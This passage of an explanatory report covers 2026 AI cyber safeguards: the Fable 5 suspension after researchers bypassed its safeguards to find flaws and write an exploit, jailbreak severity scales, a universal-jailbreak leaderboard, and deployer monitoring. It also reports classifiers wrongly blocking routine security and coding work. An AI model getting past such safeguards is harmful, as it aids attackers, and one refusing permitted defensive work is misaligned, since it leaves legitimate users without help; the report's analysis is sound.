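Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and the results roughly matched that expectation. They do not fit the view of Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, who told Mitchell that safeguards on language models fail against even the laziest attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily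 strong. Still, a well-funded criminal group can afford several days of expert work. Anthropic's stated aim is to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale, so its approach depends heavily on monitoring.

### Fallback in under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Varin Khera, chief technology officer of SECStrike.ai, interpreted this as a false positive rate of roughly 5% and told Mitchell that his team had seen significantly more false alarms than that. Both claims could be correct, because Anthropic's figure is an average across sessions and counts every trigger, while Khera was describing only the false alarms his own team had seen.

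Anthropic's figure is the share of all sessions with any fallback, whether or not the flag was right, so it isn't a false positive rate, which counts only mistaken flags on legitimate requests. It covers the classifiers for cyber, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and frontier AI development. A session may contain one request or hundreds, so the figure can't be converted into a rate per request.

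The average doesn't show which users get flagged. If security work made up 2% of sessions, all of them could fall back to Opus 4.8 and the overall figure could still be below 5%. Box similarly points out that security teams' sessions are not a representative sample.

The complaints concern work that Anthropic meant to allow. Khera's team found that terms such as "CVE" and "impact analysis" frequently triggered the fallback. Box mentions a researcher at SANS, a security training organisation, whose requests about incident response, detection engineering and basic forensics went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's list of benign uses includes incident response and questions about historical vulnerabilities. In July, the trade press article *False Positives* described blocks and fallbacks when project files contained words common in ordinary code, such as "security", "unsafe" or "hook".

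These reports come from people who had trouble, so the missing rate cannot be calculated from them either. They are consistent with Anthropic's statement that it accepted more false positives to miss fewer attacks. A false positive rate for security work alone would be much more informative for defenders than the session figure, and Anthropic could estimate one by having experts label a sample of flagged and unflagged sessions.

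Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, argues that this is a bad trade. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that defenders rely on routine coding and debugging every day, that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos models, and that attackers can use foreign or openly published models instead. She would keep some guardrails and remove those most likely to obstruct defenders. Her argument is strong for flaws that other models can find, because blocking Fable 5 from finding them barely hinders attackers. It is weaker for exploits, since no other model that Anthropic tested on ExploitBench came close to the Mythos models.

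In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi replies to such complaints that defenders were never going to get an unrestricted Mythos model. Their alternative was to use Opus 4.8 for everything, and it remained available on the same terms. On this view, a user whose requests fall back to that model 5% of the time is better off than one who uses it all the time. That seems right for most programmers. The benefit is smaller for someone whose security work constantly triggers the fallback, or for an API customer who gets a block instead of an answer.

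Anthropic later allowed one of the disputed tasks. Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September, can search source code for vulnerabilities, though it still blocks the same risky dual-use exchanges. The maintainer can ask it to find the flaw in her server code, but not to write the exploit.

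## June and July 2026: the suspension of Fable 5 and a severity scale

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for all users three days after its launch. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cyber safeguards, the US government had responded with export controls, and Anthropic saw no way to comply except by switching the model off. Nobody disputed that the safeguards had let something through, but people disagreed about how much it mattered and had no agreed way to measure that.

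### From Amazon's report to an export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The Amazon researchers got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials that Thursday, according to a Politico report summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

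It is unclear whether Amazon was testing the model on its own initiative. One of Politico's sources said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, and an Amazon spokesperson would say only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor and hosted its models, so it stood to lose money from a suspension. That makes it less likely that Amazon raised the alarm for commercial advantage.

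Accounts differ on how many bypasses the government knew about. Anthropic understood that officials had received one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote that officials had received reports of bypasses by researchers at Amazon and several other companies (CNAS (2026)). Several independent bypasses would be more worrying than one, because they would suggest a general weakness.

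The Wall Street Journal reported that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the talks ended in an ultimatum. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow and that the safeguards as a whole still worked.

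The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) points out that this included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country can count as an export, called a deemed export. CNAS describes the order as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

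Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card does not prove citizenship, and many people use the model through a business's API account, where Anthropic may not know who they are. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. The order also cut off the defenders in Project Glasswing, who were using Mythos 5 and so did not need a bypass.

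### How the models came back

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and removed the controls entirely four days later. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model or to give foreigners access in the United States. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, gives the same start and end dates for the order. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July and was due to follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

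Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that Lutnick wrote on X that his department and Anthropic had worked closely for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is striking because no American law required Anthropic to get approval before releasing the model. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". His criticism seems fair, because other developers could not have learned from the order what kind of bypass would get their own models suspended, or what repair would bring them back.

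Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests that the suspension frightened OpenAI into releasing its GPT-5.6 models in stages. This is Techzine's interpretation, and OpenAI had other reasons to be careful with models at the High level.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass had unlocked no special capability. In its statement of 12 June, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the flaws were already known and looked simple, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

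Over the next two weeks Anthropic examined Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, and tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, produced an exploit like Fable 5's.

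Kimi K2.7 is the most persuasive example on the list because its weights are public, so suspending Fable 5 could not have kept these particular results from anyone.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic named the models but gave no prompts, success rates or numbers of attempts. A model that found a flaw once in 20 tries would count the same as one that found it every time. Known flaws are also an easy test for a newer model, because its training data may include descriptions of them.

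More importantly, Anthropic compared the models' output on only one set of tasks, and the bypass might make more possible. If the technique worked on other software, Fable 5 might find a flaw there that Kimi K2.7 would miss. Anthropic concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it did not describe trying the technique on harder code. Such a test would have addressed the government's likely worry much more directly.

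Anthropic's description of the incident also changed. Its 12 June statement mentioned only finding and fixing flaws. Its 30 June account added the exploit demonstration, but still described the whole episode as routine defensive work that happened to fall inside the safety margin. However, the categories Anthropic published in July classify exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block entirely. At least one result in Amazon's report therefore seems closer to the behaviour Anthropic wanted to prevent than the company's description suggests.

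The government seems never to have published a technical reply. Its order gave no details of the national security concern, and Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence. On 26 June, CNAS was still describing the severity as contested. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same bypass, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their conversations and that the company blocks access from inside China. That block is weak reassurance, since Anthropic has itself described Chinese operators who got around its restrictions. The officials' suspicion is also weak without published evidence.

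Techzine, which is otherwise critical of Anthropic, agreed that the bypass was minor at most and did not justify such a large response, though it admitted knowing little about the specifics. That is the most reasonable view on the public evidence. Officials may have had classified information that supported a different view, but neither Anthropic's customers nor outside researchers could have taken it into account.

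Anthropic also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and later testing supports this claim. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results of 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, using harmful requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological and other weapons. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of their developers, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.

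| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI calls its method basic and the result a floor, so a skilled team with new techniques might still succeed. The test would also miss a narrow bypass like Amazon's. Still, by this measure the government had suspended one of the best-protected models on the market. The order could still be rational, because a successful jailbreak of Fable 5 could give attackers more dangerous capabilities than a jailbreak of a weaker model.

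### A classifier for one technique

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers one known technique, and developers can usually block an attack once they have examples of it, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Fable 5 would stop a new one.

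The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards, but the public knows of its favourable verdict mostly through Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If Anthropic relayed CAISI's view accurately, the department's specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as a national security problem.

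The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new classifier caused more false positives in routine coding, and that users had already found the model too restrictive when it was first released. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which in the company's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, but if Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier protected the public from very little. Its main benefit may have been to give the government a reason to lift the order.

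Anthropic soon loosened its restrictions, letting every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which Claude Opus 5 already allowed. Anthropic said that it gave the newer model a wider safety margin because of its greater cyber skill, but had adjusted the safeguards to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Less than three months after the suspension, any user of a stronger model could therefore get most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to obtain.

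### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first and for governments to decide when to act. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

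The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is at the level of a human expert, or greatly speeds up an expert's work |
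| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or nearly so |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking knowledge the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker must know about working with language models. A jailbreak that took a prompting expert a week to operate but produced an exploit few hackers could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. If it instead produced a mix of working and broken exploits that only an expert hacker could tell apart, the capability gain would be lower, because the attacker would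 be supplying some of the skill.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level.

Assessors may raise that level if they think the calculation underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in its own right, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak; or the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another open problem. The rule stops a developer from arguing the level down after the calculation, though the developer can still dispute the scores that go into it.

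### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j, which a vast number of Java programs use. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it caused a worldwide rush to patch it when it became public in December 2021.

Suppose that someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would be well above zero, so the assessor would go on to score the other three axes. The total could still be fairly low, because a technique that worked only on this vulnerability would score zero for breadth, and it would also score zero for discoverability if the finder told only the developer. The option to raise the level is meant for cases like this, where the output is a critical, unknown flaw in very widely used software.

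Now suppose that someone uses a jailbreak to get a present-day model to find the same flaw in the same code. The model does the same thing as in the first case, but vulnerability scanners already detect Log4Shell, so an attacker gains nothing new. The capability gain is zero, which ends the scoring at CJS-0.

This is sensible for ranking repairs, because a team with two jailbreak reports should start with the one that gives attackers something new. It also means that a jailbreak scored one year may need a new score the next.

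### What the scale leaves to judgement

Amazon's bypass would be CJS-0 by Anthropic's tests, because weaker models could do everything in the report. That rating would hold however easily other people could find the bypass and however many kinds of software it worked on. Someone who thought the same technique could make Fable 5 find harder flaws would score the capability gain above zero and go on to score those other factors. The scale would not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have made clear that the two sides needed to test the technique on harder code, which might have taken days instead of weeks.

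Adding the scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same starting level. For example, two hypothetical jailbreaks that score 4, 0, 1 and 0 and 1, 1, 1 and 2, in the order of the table above, both total 5. The first gives an attacker expert-level help with one rare task, while the second gives slight help that many people can obtain. Most defenders would probably worry more about the first. An assessor could raise its level, but the result would then depend on the assessor's opinion rather than the sum.

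The baseline also depends on other companies' models. If a capable rival model is easy to jailbreak, attackers can already get help from it, and a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-guarded model adds little. By FAR.AI's figures, finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost about $58. Poor safeguards at one developer could therefore lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at all the others. Each score would correctly measure the help that jailbreak added, but the total help available to attackers could keep growing without any single jailbreak being rated as serious. The Frontier Model Forum's concern about risk creep in capability thresholds applies here.

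The draft also does not appoint anyone neutral to do the scoring. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act. He has better contacts at these companies than most researchers. A shared vocabulary would help outsiders explain a finding, but a developer that did its own scoring could still dismiss it by setting the capability gain to zero.

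Alongside the scale, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that someone was already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It did not propose a level at which a government should take a model offline, although a decision to do that had caused the crisis.

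Techzine objected that Anthropic was trying to write the rules for the whole industry. Anthropic did have an interest in a scale that would score the recent bypass of its safeguards at zero. But Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass, was one of the partners working on the draft, and a severity scale that ignored existing tools would be hard to defend.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

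In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Its February report on cyber misuse had left out jailbreak prevention. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cyber safeguards, so that developers can see which weaknesses need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to the Forum's framework. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company had helped write the new version.

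The Forum uses the same four axes under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. It groups two of them under severity, which describes what an attacker gains, and two under likelihood, which describes how easily an attacker could find and use the jailbreak. The final rating runs from low to critical.

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
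| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain now sets both a maximum and a minimum for the final rating. This should reduce the problem with adding scores, because a jailbreak that gives attackers little cannot earn a high rating just because it is easy and well known. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings. Under this version, Amazon's bypass could have scored zero, and Anthropic would still have had reason to fix it.

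Anthropic's draft measured the top score for capability gain against human experts, while the Forum measures it against the same model without safeguards. As a result, complete jailbreaks of a mediocre model and of Mythos 5 could both score 3 if each offered any improvement over existing tools, even though the Mythos 5 jailbreak would be far more dangerous.

The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. At the end of 2026, the industry therefore had a fairly detailed draft standard for rating jailbreaks, but the Forum did not yet recommend using it.

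## 2024 to 2026: what deployers and cloud platforms add

Many people use AI models through a coding tool, a security product or a workplace assistant offered by a company other than the model's developer. That company, the deployer, gets the model from the developer or through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. The developer may see only a stream of requests from one business account, but the deployer knows which customer sent each request, what that customer is allowed to do in the product, which tools the agent can call and which systems it can reach.

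Deployers can add context that a classifier lacks. If an employee asks her company's assistant to test a login page, for example, the deployer can check whether she administers the server. But deployers also have a commercial reason to keep paying customers happy, and few have staff who study attackers.

### Checks, identifiers and filters

A deployer can check its customers before giving them anything an attacker would want. A security product might ask a customer to prove control of a website by placing a file on it, which is better evidence of permission to test the site than a passport. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that people can fabricate credentials and change employers, and that small organisations may not have the resources to meet strict requirements.

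The deployer can also attach an identifier to each user's requests, as OpenAI allows. The identifier can be a stable code, so the developer need not learn the user's name. Anthropic lets users of coding tools and other apps built on Claude apply for verified access. The user follows a link from the app, signs in to Anthropic's verification portal and links their app profile to their Anthropic account. If Anthropic approves the request, the user turns on the access for that profile. The highest access tier is not available this way.

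Deployers can add their own filters for requests and answers. Some filter models are openly published, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's GPT OSS Safeguard, so deployers can run them on their own servers without sending conversations to another company. These models screen for many kinds of harmful content, and deployers would need to test them on cyber requests before relying on them.

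Filtering is often easier for a deployer than for the developer. The developer has to allow every legitimate use of a general model, whereas an insurance company can block all requests for code in its customer service chatbot. A company that sells a programming assistant benefits much less, because its customers' ordinary work looks like an attacker's.

### CodeShield and insecure code

Meta's CodeShield, released in 2024, uses static analysis to inspect code as a language model generates it, without running the code. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it looks for weak cryptographic functions and other insecure patterns in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It matches fixed patterns, so it is faster and more predictable than an AI classifier, but it may miss problems that depend on context.

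The Forum lists CodeShield among its safeguards against cyber misuse, but the tool mainly protects honest programmers from publishing unsafe code. It does little against deliberate misuse, because malicious code can be well written. For example, a check for weak cryptography would pass ransomware that uses strong encryption correctly, even though its victims are less likely to recover their files. A deployer could add patterns for known malware, but a model can write new code that does the same thing and matches none of them.

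### Tools, networks and logs

Deployers can limit an agent's tools without having to judge the user's intentions. If the agent in a code review product can only read a repository and run tests on an isolated machine with no internet connection, it cannot break into a stranger's server, even if a user deceives the model. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the operators connected Claude Code to their own penetration testing tools. A deployer could prevent this in a product where it chooses the tools. But a user can copy code out of the product and run it elsewhere, so these limits restrict the agent's actions much more than the information it gives.

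In *Google Cloud expands Claude support on Agent Platform*, Mitchell (2026) reports that businesses can apply the same access policies, network controls and logging to Claude as to their other cloud services. Anthropic makes some of these controls a condition of verified access. Organisations that want to do penetration testing must attest that they control outbound network connections. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose verified access until it is back within the limit.

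Rate limits work best against fast, automated attacks. A deployer knows roughly how much a customer of a given size uses the product, so it can set a limit that honest customers rarely reach. An attacker who works slowly can stay below it. Logs help detect slow attacks if someone reads them. On some cloud platforms, the deployer's logs may be the only record of what its customers asked the model.

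### A vulnerability scanner built on Claude

Anthropic's general models can already search source code for vulnerabilities, so a company selling a vulnerability scanner built on Claude may not need verified access if the scanner only searches a customer's code repository and lists flaws with suggested repairs. The company would need verified access if the scanner also had to confirm each flaw by testing it, because the ordinary classifiers may interrupt those tests.

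A company approved for its own security work needs separate approval for each service or product it offers customers. Anthropic can remove a company from the program for serving customers without that approval. The rules depend on how directly customers can access the model.

| Type | What the scanner's customers can do | October 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work from the company's staff, who run the model | Open to applications | Open |
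| Constrained product | Start a scan and see a processed report, but not instruct the model or see its raw output | Not open | Open for Defense Access, the lowest tier, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Write their own instructions or read the model's answers directly | Not open | Not open |

In the managed version, an employee of the company providing the scan runs it and sends the customer a report or repaired code. Anthropic requires that the customer own or operate the code and systems. The company providing the scan must make six security commitments and name an officer who signs off on the application. It must then ensure that employees check ownership and review everything before it goes to the customer.

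In the constrained version, software does what the employee did. The company might limit the report to each flaw's location, severity and suggested repair. The software discards any test code the model writes to confirm a flaw. The company also has to prevent customers from giving the model their own instructions through the scanner's settings or text in the uploaded code.

If the company adds a box where customers can ask Claude about a finding, the scanner becomes an unconstrained product, which Anthropic does not yet allow under verified access. The company could still offer the box using a general model with ordinary safeguards, but it would have to run this traffic in a separate workspace without verified access.

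For a constrained scanner, the rules imply roughly this division of work:

| Problem | Anthropic | The scanner company |
|---|---|---|
| A customer tries to get ransomware | Forbids extortion at every tier and screens the traffic | Gives customers no way to make the request |
| A customer wants a working exploit for a flaw | Leaves exploit development out of Defense Access | Keeps the model's raw output from customers |
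| A customer scans stolen code | Usually cannot tell who owns the code | Checks ownership before the scan |
| A thief takes over a customer's account | May see only the company's traffic | Looks for unusual activity and closes the account |

The last two problems fall mostly to the company. Ownership is the harder one, because anyone can upload open-source code that other organisations run, and a list of its flaws helps an intruder even without exploits. The company could report serious new flaws to the maintainers first and to the customer later, but that would delay results for customers who only want to know whether the open-source software they depend on is safe.

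### Who stores the records and who reads them

The cloud platform is a third party whose rules affect whether anyone can detect an attack spread over many requests. Before 2026, the developer often saw none of the traffic on these platforms. According to an older version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the company had no access, with an exception, to customers' prompts and answers on Amazon's and Google's platforms. Similarly, OpenAI does not receive customers' prompts to the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells directly, so Microsoft has to look for abuse itself.

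When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began requiring customers to let Bedrock share their data with Anthropic, which wanted to keep it for 30 days and have people review it. InfoQ (2026) noted that some teams had chosen Bedrock specifically because their data stayed inside it. By November, AWS had stopped the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores Fable traffic for up to 30 days, its own staff may review it, and Anthropic does not receive it.

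The table compares the main arrangements in 2026. The Microsoft entry dates from May and the others from November.

| Platform and models | What the platform stores | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude Fable | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff |
| Amazon Bedrock: OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS mentions only automated checks |
| Google Cloud: Claude Mythos and Fable, OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff, for flagged prompts |
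| Google Cloud: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Traffic that Google chooses to log, up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Google staff, but by default not for customers with a negotiated master agreement |
| Microsoft Foundry: OpenAI models | Samples of suspicious activity, when they need human review | Microsoft staff, unless the customer has an exemption |

Google Cloud also requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools examine the data there.

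Google exempts customers with master agreements from human review by default, even when they use the cyber-permissive version of its own model, Argon. This is surprising because that version is presumably more useful to an attacker than the ordinary one. These customers are probably large, well-known companies, which lowers the risk of an impostor but not of a dishonest employee. Microsoft also lets approved customers turn off storage and human review, though automated checks may continue. It can restrict or suspend customers if it finds severe or recurring abuse, but it acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review.

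On Bedrock, data retention depends on the model as well as the customer's settings. A customer can forbid retention for its whole account but allow it in a single project. Fable then works only in that project, and calls from elsewhere return an error. Claude Opus 4.8 also works in that project, but Bedrock does not store its traffic, regardless of the customer's settings. If the scanner company used Opus 4.8 through Bedrock and kept no logs of its own, nobody could later reconstruct an attack that a customer had spread over many scans.

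AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also makes the company responsible for what its customers enter and what the model generates. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the account and may suspend access if nobody replies. The scanner could therefore go offline for every customer if one of them abuses it and the company misses the email. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* similarly applies to partners that resell the most capable models.

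### Bedrock and verified access

AWS and Anthropic describe human review on Bedrock differently. AWS said in November that its staff may review Fable traffic. On 2 December, Anthropic still said that Bedrock did not support human review of automated safety flags, which verified access requires by default. AWS may have had permission to review traffic but no process that met Anthropic's requirements, though neither company explains the difference.

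Anthropic offers verified access on Bedrock only to organisations exempt from data retention. Oddly, this means that a bank with an exemption can do advanced security work there and leave no stored record with AWS or Anthropic, while a similar bank that agrees to 30 days of storage cannot do that work. Anthropic presumably knows the exempt organisations well, but if one of their accounts were stolen, investigators would have the least evidence.

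This is also a reversal, because Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form stated in April that organisations with zero data retention were not eligible for the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI had similar concerns that month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI's more permissive models might come with limits on zero retention, especially on third-party platforms, where the company can see less about the user and the purpose of a request.

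Anthropic announced its long-term answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September 2026 after working with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of them for signs of cyberattacks or stolen passwords. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that flags go directly to the customer's staff, and Anthropic employees do not need to review them. The Stack noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. Anthropic's system was still not generally available in early December, and eligible customers had zero retention in the meantime.

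Sending flags to the customer makes sense if a thief or a dishonest employee is misusing its account, because its security team can find out who was using it. It works badly if the attackers run the organisation, because they learn from the flag that someone has noticed. Anthropic does not rely entirely on the customer, since it keeps its live classifiers running and can withdraw the arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some products built on Claude may extend zero retention to their own business customers, in which case the contract between the two companies needs to settle who investigates a flag.

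### Models that anyone can run

None of these arrangements binds a person who downloads an openly published model. That person is both deployer and user, and so can leave out the filters, keep no logs and train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

Many people use open models through a hosting company instead of running them themselves, and the host can monitor its customers like any other deployer. However, hosts may monitor open models less than closed ones. AWS stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but exempts the open ones, such as gpt-oss-120b. An attacker who finds one host too strict can move to another that offers the same model.

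How much this matters depends on what open models can do. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that the leading open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. AISI tested two Chinese models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated network exercises, the main one of which takes 32 steps.

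| Open model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose gap on the network seems to be more than seven months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such exercises, and again no defenders respond to the attack. But AISI did not try to maximise the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

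The models' own safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals. Cost was no obstacle either. At list prices, a full network run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The midpoint has since fallen by about a third, from eight months to five and a half.

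### Is a few months' delay worth having?

Critics of strict blocking can use these figures to argue that it only delays attackers. Katie Moussouris, for one, objects that attackers can switch to open models while defenders have to deal with the false positives. If the gap of four to seven months holds for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open equivalent would appear between August and November. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, the safeguards on any one model will be useful only for a short time.

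The case for blocking is that those months are valuable. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, and Anthropic saw the head start it gave its Glasswing partners in a similar way. One security executive estimates that a serious flaw found by AI takes two weeks to patch on average, and four months is more than eight times as long. Each new closed model also restarts the period, so blocking can keep attackers some months behind for as long as closed models stay ahead.

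Blocking seems worthwhile for abilities that no open model has, but much less so for anything GLM-5.2 can already do. Developers should therefore loosen their blocks as open models improve, as Anthropic tries to do for flaws that other models can find. The delay is also worth much less to organisations that cannot use it, such as a small water company with no security staff, unless a supplier or security firm repairs their software.

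## August to December 2026: safeguards for models at the Critical level

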